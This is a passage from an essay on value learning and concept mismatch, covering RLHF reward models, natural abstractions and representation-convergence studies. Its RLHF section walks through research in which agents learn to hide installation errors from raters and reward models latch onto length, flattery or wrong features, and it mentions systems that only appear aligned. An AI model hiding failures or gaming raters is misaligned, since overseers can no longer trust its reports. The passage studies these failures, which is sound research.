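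Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have since proved when translation is guaranteed to work. Two agents must make the same predictions about a pair of observations, and each must have a latent variable that fully explains how the observations are related. Even then, one agent's variable is certain to be a function of the other's only if that first variable can be determined from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting this condition, since we can estimate it from any large enough part of the gas. "Natural" fails because Nina can't tell from a label whether food is healthy, and because she and the learner make different predictions about the bars. The theorem is part of research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts.

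In a discussion of *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, the author mostly agrees that any correct way of modeling human mistakes would also handle those that come from having different concepts. That may be true, but it doesn't make the problem easier. To count Nina's choice of bars as a mistake, the learner has to infer what she would have bought otherwise, and that depends on what she would want if she stopped believing that natural food was a single kind.

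### Her concepts now, or the ones she would have if informed?

A robot that shops for Nina could act on her current concept of natural food, act on the concept she would have if she knew more, or ask her.

If the robot acts on Nina's present concept, she stays in charge of her own diet. She can predict what the robot will buy and check that it has done so, and nobody has to guess what she would think in other circumstances. The concept may also matter to her in itself. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that preferences are not enough to define human values, and instead defines them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. On that view, Nina might value the idea of natural food, and a robot that considered only her health would miss this. But if she buys the bars to stay healthy, a robot that keeps supplying them is acting on a belief she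 would gladly give up.

The case for using informed concepts is that people often want this themselves. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives the example of depression. We talk about it as one underlying condition, but many psychologists regard it as a set of problems that reinforce each other. Someone who thinks of it as one condition might still trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is better than she can. Demski suggests that an AI should use whatever models people believe will track the things they care about. Nina might trust a dietitian about her health, but perhaps not about whether vitamins from a factory are natural.

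However, Nina could end up with any of several concepts after becoming better informed. Demski imagines people who base their whole morality on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep their values and drop the explanation, drop everything they had justified by ghosts, including honesty and family, or go through their values one by one. They wouldn't necessarily trust their first reaction, and Demski thinks they would need philosophical help. Nina might likewise switch to peas, keep avoiding additives as a matter of taste, or decide that she had really cared about farming.

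Her choice among these could depend on how she heard the news. Soares warns that a very capable system searching for moral arguments that people would accept might find some that are extremely persuasive but invalid. Asking people to check the arguments wouldn't help much, because the arguments would already have persuaded them. Stuart Armstrong works on extending concepts to new situations, which he calls *concept extrapolation* and considers central to AI alignment. But in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says it is really not clear what to do in extreme cases.

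A robot that replaces Nina's bars with peas, because a better-informed Nina would want peas, could also be called paternalistic, since it overrides an adult's choice for her own good. John Stuart Mill discusses a similar case in *On Liberty*, in which a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is sure to collapse and there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks we should warn him and let him decide. Nina's bars are only risky, and there is time to warn her. But a robot that knows about the sugar and says nothing is also making a choice on her behalf, so acting on her present concept doesn't fully avoid the charge of paternalism.

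The robot can ask Nina what she wants, but only in terms she understands. If it asks whether she wants natural food, she will say yes, and it will have learned nothing. To ask something useful, it must first explain that some food without additives is bad for her, and the explanation may change the concept it was asking about. Soares notes that any question affects the person who answers it. A system that scores well when people's preferences are satisfied also has a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy, for instance by telling her that only the label matters.

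For ordinary shopping, I think explaining and then asking is still the best policy. The robot can keep several interpretations of "natural" and ask only when they conflict. It can buy the oats without asking, because they qualify under every column of the table, but it should tell her about the sugar before it buys more bars. This policy works less well for machines whose models differ so much from ours that they can't explain the choice to us.

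### What Alice wants once she knows about the doors

Alice's case looks much easier, because learning that the buildings are unlocked changes only her map of the city. If she prefers the bakery, her present values and her informed ones both favor going there. A guide that tells her about the door gives her a fact she would want, and she can still ignore it.

Even so, the news gives her something new to evaluate, because she had no reason to form an opinion about walking through other people's hallways while she thought every building was solid. Suppose the bakery is worth 3 points more to her than the fast food restaurant. She will now go to the bakery if cutting through a stranger's building would bother her by 1 point, but she will still get fast food if it would bother her by 5. Her earlier trips fit both possibilities equally well.

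The guide should therefore be careful about what it infers if Alice hears about the door and still doesn't use it. Given the figures from her three trips, a learner that considers only destinations, as the joint learner did, would treat her refusal as nine-to-one evidence that she prefers fast food.

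## Does preference training of language models make the same error?

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of answers. A judgment depends on how the rater understood the answer, much as Alice's trips depend on which buildings she thinks she can walk through. The usual training method ignores this and treats judgments as if raters had understood the answers correctly.

### From comparisons to a reward

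In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the one she prefers. A neural network called a *reward model* gives each answer a score. Developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of choosing A over B are the exponential of A's score minus B's. If three out of four raters prefer A, its best-fitting score is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

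The network scores the answer itself, but the rater responds to what she believes about it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. They were right that grasping the ball was good, but the learner attached their approval to having the hand in front of the ball.

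In one respect, preference training is worse than Alice's case, where the doors stay in place. Training strengthens whatever behavior raters approve of, including behavior they approve of only because they misread it, so it tends to lead the model toward the kinds of behavior they misjudge.

### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters who can't see everything an agent did. In its main example, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it.

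Suppose an agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if it tries to install CUDA and fails, and 1 more if it hides the failure. When it hides a failure, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. The rater thinks both explanations are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 point and a hidden failure −5, so she values the log at the average, −2. She can recognize an open failure and correctly values it at −4. She therefore rates a hidden failure 2 points higher than an open one, though it is really 1 point worse.

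| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |

With unlimited comparisons, standard training selects the behavior that looks best to the rater, so the agent learns to hide its errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than five-sixths sure that a log showing no errors concealed a failure.

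Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it relative to the best policy if raters overestimate its results by more on average and it looks better to them. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but she values this at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding one. This is called *overjustification*. The agent earns less true reward than the best policy would, but raters underestimate it less.

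Lang and colleagues prove that, if what happened fully determines what raters see, at least one of these faults must appear whenever standard training and the true rewards favor different policies.

A designer who knew what the rater believes on seeing each log could do better by having the learner model her as comparing logs by the average value of what she thinks may have happened in each. This resembles inverse construal, except that the designer supplies her beliefs instead of the learner inferring them. The correction restores the right answer if every reward change that matters would also change at least one of her averages.

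The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a learner can infer only an average of the two cases' values from her feedback. The learner could give an enormous reward to success with errors suppressed and a very low one to success without, and still predict her choices perfectly. An agent trained on those rewards would keep suppressing error messages.

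In four simulated tests, training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy three times, while standard training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't determine the answer. They also prove that when feedback does determine the answer, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But someone still has to specify the rater's beliefs, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system.

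The rater in this example is missing information. She knows what a failed installation is, and showing her the full record would solve the problem.

### When raters see everything and still misread it

A full record doesn't help a rater who reads every line of a program and misses a security flaw. Lang and Forré extend the theory to cover her by describing beliefs in terms of features:

true value = Σ λᵢ Rᵢ

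her rating = Σ εᵢ Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is how much she values feature i, λᵢ is how much of it the program has, and εᵢ is how much of it she thinks the program has.

In one of their examples, given here with invented numbers, a rater gives 2 points to code that works and takes off 10 for a vulnerability. She misses the vulnerability in one program and rates it 2, when by her own standards it deserves −8. If she never notices a vulnerability, her ratings are equally compatible with loving vulnerabilities and hating them. But if she spots one in a second program and rates that program −8, a learner that knows what she noticed each time can work out that she takes off 10 points for a vulnerability and correct her rating of the first program. A standard reward model might learn from the same two ratings to penalize only the vulnerabilities that people can spot.

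The conditions for this are demanding. The learner has to know which features matter to the rater, how to detect them in any program, and what the rater believed about each program she rated. Her beliefs must also vary enough across the examples to separate the features. In particular, if some kind of flaw can occur, she must sometimes notice it, unless the learner already knows something else about her values that makes up for the missing evidence.

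Lang and Forré show that the learner can use different features from the rater's, as long as a linear conversion turns its features into hers and its account of her beliefs into her actual beliefs. The learner's own model must also leave no ambiguity. They suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large language model, which would have to represent human concepts in a suitable form. To simulate the rater's beliefs, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this simulation their most precarious assumption and offer the scheme as a proposal for others to test.

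A rater who misses a vulnerability in plain view makes a construal error, like overlooking the bike lane. If she lacked the concept altogether, she would never notice vulnerabilities, and her ratings alone could not show what she would think of them if she understood them.

### Means mistaken for ends

Raters often like a step because of where it leads. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes agents that learned a reward for this game from human feedback and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because the reward credited them for being close to the key.

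The paper's main example reduces the problem to three states. The numbers below are the ones it uses for illustration.

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 0 | Stay, or try to leave, which works one time in 15 |
| Means | −1 | Stay, or go on to the end |
| End | 20 | Return to the ordinary state |

The best policy keeps going around the circuit and earns about 1.1 per step on average. The worst goes to the means and stays there, earning −1. But someone who judges states by what they lead to will rate the means highly, because the end is only one step away. The means is worth about 16.8 more than the ordinary state, counting future rewards and assuming the agent acts well from then on.

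If the learned reward is a weighted mixture of the true reward and this forward-looking value, then with these numbers the agent stays at the means forever once the forward-looking value's weight exceeds about 13%. The paper proves that any fixed weight, however small, produces this worst outcome if the end is rewarding enough and the ordinary state is hard enough to leave.

Standard preference training can produce much more than a slight mixture. Under the assumptions of a second theorem, raters compare single steps from the same starting point and count both the immediate reward and everything they expect to follow. With unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the usual method then learns only the forward-looking value, up to a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture. The result about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that real learned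 rewards are unlikely to be such an exact mixture.

These raters may know all the facts and share all the learner's concepts. The learner is wrong about how they make comparisons, so this is rationality misspecification. A construal error can add to it if raters are mistaken about what a state leads to, because the learned reward will include their mistake. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model of choice that includes people's expectations about future rewards, so that a learner can try to separate people's goals from their beliefs.

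### Rewards for the wrong feature

A reward model can predict people's choices very accurately and still have learned the wrong reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. They generated the comparisons from a known reward function, so no rater could misunderstand anything, and they gave the models all the information they needed. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

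| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it farther back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving it back, and the robot then carried the spoon toward the patient's head and even behind it. As with the laptop that never moves, the examples were too similar for the model to distinguish "close to the mouth" from "far back".

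Reward models for language still have this problem. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that these models rely on length and formatting. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that reward models overfit to length and an overly agreeable tone. But *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave longer answers lower scores on mathematical problems.

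Lu and colleagues train a second network to infer the prompt's request from the answer alone, and they use its errors to correct the reward model. The second network picked shorter and less flattering answers with 87.7% accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues instead add training pairs whose answers differ in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, along with pairs labeled as ties whose answers differ mainly in things that don't matter.

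Srivastava and colleagues ask a language model to decide what matters. This is reasonable for factual accuracy, but less clearly so for length. One rater may choose a long answer because she mistakes length for thoroughness, while another may choose it because she likes detail. Teaching the reward model to ignore length would correct the first rater's mistake but also override the second rater's taste.

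### What raters mean by "helpful"

Suppose someone writes that her dog has died and asks what to do. One reply explains how to arrange a cremation, another consoles her, and raters have to choose the more helpful reply. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

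If 60% choose the practical reply, the reward model scores it higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.4, as though everyone had the same slight preference for it. But the raters might all agree about which reply they would send to a grieving friend and disagree only about what the word means. That would be concept mismatch in the narrow sense. Giving the raters more information about the replies would not remove it, and asking them again would not reveal it, because each rater uses the word consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question in such cases, and using personalized reward models only when people actually want different things.

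Developers have sometimes left the meaning of their terms open on purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit".

The evidence on how much this matters is mostly indirect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of raters' disagreements into ten categories. They found that most disagreements came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style, and that standard reward models failed to account for them. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, which reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These effects on the labels are large, but they don't show how much a reward model trained on the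 labels would change. They also come from raters who contradicted themselves, not from raters who consistently meant different things. A more direct test would give two groups of raters different definitions of "helpful", fit a reward model to each group's choices, and compare the models.

A language model may also use words like "helpful" and "harmless" differently from people. This matters because some developers have a model edit its own answers to better fit such words and then train it on the edits. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) compared how such words change a model's writing with how people expect them to change it. Asking Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to be "enthusiastic" made its writing more dishonest 97% of the time. When it edited text to be "humorous", the result was more demeaning every time.

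Jones and colleagues were searching for surprising pairs of words, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. Larger models may do better, and the researchers did not train a reward model on the results. But they warn that another AI system acting as judge might not catch the error, since it could accept a dishonest article as a good example of an enthusiastic one.

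## Do the human-like concepts of pretrained models remove the problem?

The robot that carried a mug over a laptop had only the features its designers gave it. Developers now often start from a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict huge amounts of text or images before anyone trains it for a particular job. Such a model can generate text stating that coffee ruins laptops, and the language-guided methods of choosing features already rely on this ability. Concept mismatch might therefore be mainly a problem for older machines that started with a short list of features.

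### The optimistic case

John Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, also gave one of the best-known arguments for optimism, in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. It contains everything there is to know about the trees, but someone would still have to work out which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks trained for prediction, by contrast, often contain a single unit, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees, although nobody designed it to.

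Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*. Most details of a tree, such as the exact position of each molecule, make no detectable difference to anything far away, because noise drowns them out. The concept of a tree keeps the information that still matters at a distance, including what one tree reveals about others. A person or machine that can't track every molecule will predict better by using summaries like this. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that people and machines will end up with many of the same summaries.

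Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Evolution put our values together haphazardly, but it did the same with trees. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values.

If pretrained models already have a concept of what people want, learning from human feedback becomes much easier. The learner only has to pick out that concept rather than construct it from a limited set of examples, so even very noisy feedback might be enough. Wentworth put the chance of this working at 10–20% if the concept exists, and at about 10% overall. But he thought that success would give a better result than anything inverse reinforcement learning could produce. At best, that method finds a reward function that approximates human values,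 whereas this system would pursue a basically correct model of them.

Three years later, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that part of this had already happened. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long warned that human values would be hard to specify. In a story by one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally does what people mean and can tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person.

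Barnett thinks it is important that GPT-4 does this openly, because a system could understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. If a system answers reliably, designers could use it as a value function. He claims only that human values now look easier to specify than those researchers expected, not that GPT-4 cares about them.

Both arguments apply to the example of the woman at the curb. Any recent language model can generate the statement that people don't want bicycles to hit them. Pretraining therefore gives the learner a much better starting estimate of which reward functions are plausible.

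### Do different models arrive at the same concepts?

If natural abstractions exist, separately trained models should come to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is happening, even between models trained on text and models trained on images, and that all of them are converging on one statistical model of reality. The paper suggests three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favors simple solutions.

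They also worked out an idealized case, in which text and images each preserve all the information about a series of events. Certain learners then arrive at the same measure of similarity from either source:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

Here P(a) is how often a occurs, and P(a | b) is how often a occurs near b. Two things are similar if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

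Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they measured how much its nearest neighbors in a vision model overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models. But the overlap only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

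Several studies have since reexamined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. They shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions, which leaves only chance agreement, and used the results to correct the scores. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close together, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

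Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned the agreement about neighbors. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so a car's closest neighbors might not be very close. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find cars photographed in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the researchers looked for ten neighbors among 15 million pictures, but stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the collection. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently, and that neither better language models nor richer captions close the gap.

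Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the most recent of these studies, that the disagreement comes partly from the measures. An item's ten nearest neighbors are closer together in a larger collection, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. They also attribute the weakening of the overall trend to a correction for choosing the best-matching pair of layers. In one family of models, this correction changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85, but when they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging on the same overall arrangement.

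A machine can share people's broad categories and still misinterpret their behavior. The woman at the curb stepped onto asphalt that was also a bike lane, and a machine that represented both as "street" would miss the distinction that matters. Models could also agree with one another and still differ from people. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often design AI systems to imitate human reasoning, so convergence toward human-like representations may partly reflect that choice.

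### Are they people's concepts?

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854 everyday objects. They collected about 4.7 million judgments each from ChatGPT-3.5, which saw written descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw pictures, and compared them with a similar number from people. From each set of judgments, they derived 66 scales on which to place every object.

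Many of the scales were easy to interpret, such as those measuring how closely an object is related to animals or food. When the researchers used the scales to sort objects into 18 categories, they got 83.4% right with ChatGPT's scales, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with people's, compared with about 10% by chance. They also compared two open models with people on how similar 48 objects were. The correlation was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which handles images, and 0.51 for the text-only Llama 3.1.

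This is impressive, since the models are all old now and had no special training in the task. But some differences were systematic. People had scales for redness, blackness and tube-like shapes that the models lacked, while the models had narrower categories, such as vegetables and headwear. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a related gap across about 4,442 concepts. Models without sensory experience did worst on features that depend on the senses and movement. These features may matter a good deal to someone who wants a robot to hand her a hot mug.

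Vision models have a different weakness. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested them on three kinds of odd-one-out problems. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as most people did. The last column shows how reliably people agreed with one another.

| What the problem compares | Original models | Retrained models | People |
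|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Objects within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two objects from one category and one from another | About 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

On very different categories, the worst original model did hardly better than guessing, which would give 33%. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they shared a texture, color or background. The retrained models could beat the human score because they had to match the majority, and individual people often disagree with it.

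To retrain them, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one vision model to fit existing human judgments. They used it to label many new image triplets and trained the other models on those labels. The retraining also helped the models classify new kinds of image from a single example, improving results in 32 of 40 tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that also handles text, did about as well as the better original vision models but worse than the retrained ones.

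These results need not contradict Koepke and colleagues' finding that models agree best on coarse distinctions. Their study tested whether different models group cars with other cars, and the last row of the table suggests that most models draw such boundaries much as people do. The models in the first row did poorly at capturing how whole categories are related, for instance that dogs and fish are both animals although they look different.

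*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compares language models with classic psychological data on categories. The models' categories broadly matched people's, but the models were poor at capturing which members of a category people find typical. This could matter for a robot sent out for "some fruit", since the person who sent it probably expects apples rather than olives.

A model can also describe a concept correctly but be unable to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but often failed to recognize examples or produce their own. One model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When a person explains a rhyme scheme correctly, we can usually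 assume they could follow it. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a good definition is still weak evidence that a model will use the concept when it interprets behavior.

Rane and colleagues make a similar point about a model's internal representations. If these resemble ours, that is a clue to the model's concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses them as we do. They mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background.

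Even so, pretrained models represent far more human concepts than any designer could list, and researchers can correct some of the differences between the models' concepts and people's if they have enough human judgments to train on.

### What would knowing about bike lanes settle?

Suppose a machine watching the woman at the curb has exactly the concept of a bike lane that a city planner has. We would still need to ask three more questions about it:

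- Does it use the concept when it interprets her step?
- Does it allow for the possibility that she isn't using it?
- Does its training favor getting her values right, or something that usually goes along with that?

Sometimes a machine lacks the concept. Rane and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because, in their account, it had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. Better pretraining should make failures like this less common.

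At the curb, however, the naive observer can make its mistake only because it knows about the lane. A machine with no concept of bike lanes would have taken the strip for ordinary asphalt and expected no collision, so it would have learned nothing from her step about how she values collisions. A more accurate concept of a bike lane would not have helped the naive observer, because such a concept contains no information about what she had noticed.

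As machines learn more about streets, they will also know about more things that a person might overlook.

A pretrained model may have learned about people as well as streets, so its initial odds against anyone wanting a collision might be a million to one instead of a thousand to one. This helps, but it may not be enough if the model's assumptions about how people overlook things are wrong. If it treats each oversight as a separate one-in-ten chance, it will still reach the wrong conclusion, after six steps onto the lane instead of three. It could plausibly have learned from human writing that oversights tend to persist, but it would have to use that knowledge to avoid the mistake.

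General knowledge of human values helps much less with Alice, who goes to the fast food restaurant because she wrongly thinks the buildings between her and the bakery are closed. A machine that ignored this mistake would infer that she likes fast food. Plenty of people do, so neither the model's knowledge of human values nor a person checking its work would give any reason to doubt the conclusion. Barnett's argument works best when the wrong answer is something hardly anybody would want. Pretraining may therefore remove the mistakes that are easiest to notice and leave the ones that look reasonable.

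### Tests with people who don't know something

*SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) tests whether language models take account of what a person doesn't know. In one of its short stories, Mary picks up a can of chips in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips are moldy, but she can't see that through the can.

GPT-4o almost always answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mold, but it correctly predicted what people like her would do next only about half the time. When told that she had paid for the chips and asked whether this was reasonable, it gave the right answer in only about 15% of cases. It usually judged her as if she knew about the mold, even though it had the concept of mold and could recognize that she was unaware of it.

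This is very close to the naive observer's mistake at the curb. It was also easy to correct. Both scores rose above 90% when the researchers reminded the model of its own answer about what Mary knew and had it reason from there. The model could take her ignorance into account but usually didn't without that help.

*MMToM-QA* (Jin et al., 2024) used a task closer to inverse reinforcement learning. Models were given video and text of someone searching a home and asked what she believed or was looking for. She was sometimes wrong about where things were. People answered 93% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4V answered 44% correctly, no better than guessing between the two options.

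The researchers then built a system that considered combinations of beliefs and goals, and used a language model to estimate how likely the person's actions were under each combination. This raised the score to about 77%. The method is a form of joint inference in which the language model supplies probabilities that a designer would otherwise have to invent.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and current ones may well pass both tests. But the story about Mary mentions the mold, so a model only has to work out that she can't see it. A machine watching a street isn't told about the bike lane or that the woman missed it. It would have to think of that oversight itself, among many others she might have made.

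There is also more recent evidence that a model can recognize something when asked and fail to act on it. In Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos 5, copies of the model usually recognized output from real systems when shown it alone, but the model rarely acknowledged such signs during its task. This finding concerned the model's view of its own situation, but a machine that interprets people during a task could have the same difficulty.

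### What the training selects

Even a model that understands a person's values perfectly may not learn to pursue them. A model that understands people well will also have a good idea of what they approve of, and a rater's approval differs from her values when she misreads an answer.

For example, the rater who read the software agent's logs gave higher ratings when the agent hid errors, although showing them was better by her own standards. A model that used its concept of her values would predict those ratings wrongly, so training to match them favors a model that uses its concept of what she would approve of, which predicts them correctly.

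Wentworth anticipated this difficulty. His proposal requires feedback that is good enough to pick out human values but too noisy for the learner to work out how people produced it. He acknowledged that such feedback may not exist, and more capable models will presumably find it easier to work out how people produce their ratings. Wentworth hoped that developers might find suitable training by trial and error. But he thought the most likely failure was a system that only appears to do what they want, because developers who work by trial and error tend to keep such systems.

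Barnett's proposal is less exposed to this problem, because it asks the model which outcomes are good instead of assuming that the model pursues good outcomes. But developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters tend to prefer a comfortable answer about what is good for them, the model may learn to give it.

Pretraining reduces concept mismatch most when the learner would otherwise lack a concept, such as the distance between a mug and a laptop. It helps less with fine detail and with features that depend on the senses. The learner must still find out which concepts a particular person was using on a particular occasion, and pretraining doesn't ensure that training will select her values over her approval.

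A language model could also make joint inference more practical. A designer can't list every construal a person might have, but the model could suggest the few most likely ones, with rough probabilities. Its suggestions would probably be more reliable for oversights that people often write about, such as forgetting to check for bicycles, than for those they never discover, as Alice may never find out about the doors.

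## Must agreement on concepts be measured before a learned reward is trusted?

A developer who builds on a pretrained model gets many human concepts with it, but she doesn't know which of them match the ones her users act on. She might therefore want to measure how far the system agrees with people on concepts before she lets it act on a learned reward. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues make the stronger claim that we have to align concepts before we can even attempt to align values.

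Someone who says that learning values depends on shared concepts could mean any of four things:

- Agreement is necessary, so a machine can't learn a person's values without it.
- Agreement is sufficient, so a machine that has it will get her values right.
- Agreement is helpful, so a machine that has more of it will usually learn faster or make fewer mistakes.
- Agreement comes first, so a machine has to reach it before it starts learning values.

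Rane and colleagues hold that agreement on concepts is necessary and comes first. They evidently don't think it is sufficient, since they point out that people disagree about values, often violently, despite conceiving of the world in very similar ways.

### The case for putting concepts first

Their argument is informal, but we can reconstruct it as three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a person values, and what her behavior reveals about it, depends on the concepts she is using.
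2. A machine can't interpret her behavior correctly unless it can represent the situation as she does.
3. It can do that only if it shares her concepts.
4. So it must share her concepts before it can learn her values.

In support, Rane and colleagues suggest that an adult and a young child might struggle to agree on how to divide juice fairly, because the child thinks the taller glass holds more.

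This example also shows the flaw in the third premise. The adult can work out that the child reaches for the tall glass because she wants more juice. He can represent her view without holding it, so he doesn't have to give up the concept of volume. The child can't do the same for an adult who picks a short, wide glass because it holds more. So a learner needs a range of concepts wide enough to cover the other person's, but the two don't have to agree.

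The joint learner was in the adult's position because its model of Alice's city correctly represented the buildings as unlocked, and it only had to allow for the possibility that she thought otherwise. A learner that shared her construal would also have inferred that she prefers the bakery, but it would have been useless for guiding her, because its model would have missed the unlocked doors too.

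Rane and colleagues could fairly reply that Alice and the joint learner shared the concepts of a door and a bakery and differed only about a fact. Joint inference doesn't show that a machine needs no human concepts. The robot with no feature for distance from the laptop could not represent what the person guiding it cared about. So a weaker version of the third premise still holds, which is that the learner must be able to represent whatever the person uses to decide.

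Even this applies only to differences that matter. If Alice and the learner disagree about which buildings count as old, and she doesn't choose her coffee or her route by the age of buildings, the disagreement does no harm. But a mismatch can do harm even when the feature is missing from her reward function. In the story, Alice cares only about where she gets her coffee, yet the mistake about doors reversed the learner's estimate of her taste. A mismatch is harmless only if it affects neither what she wants nor what she expects her actions to do.

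Even if an observer and the person observed agreed on every concept, most of the work of inferring that person's values would remain. Two city planners can have the same concept of a bike lane and disagree about whether the city needs more of them. The naive observer at the curb may also have shared every concept with the woman he misread.

The claim that concepts must be learned before preferences is hard to reconcile with Rane and colleagues' account of how people come to agree on concepts. They say people adjust their concepts through interaction, which helps them resolve misunderstandings while they solve problems together. A cleaning robot might learn what someone means by "tidy" by putting her papers in a drawer and hearing her complain. It would learn something about both her concept and her preferences from the complaint, and it could hardly learn one before the other.

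A machine may learn features and rewards in whatever order works, but someone should test both before the machine acts on them in situations where a mistake would matter.

### How much does a human-like representation help?

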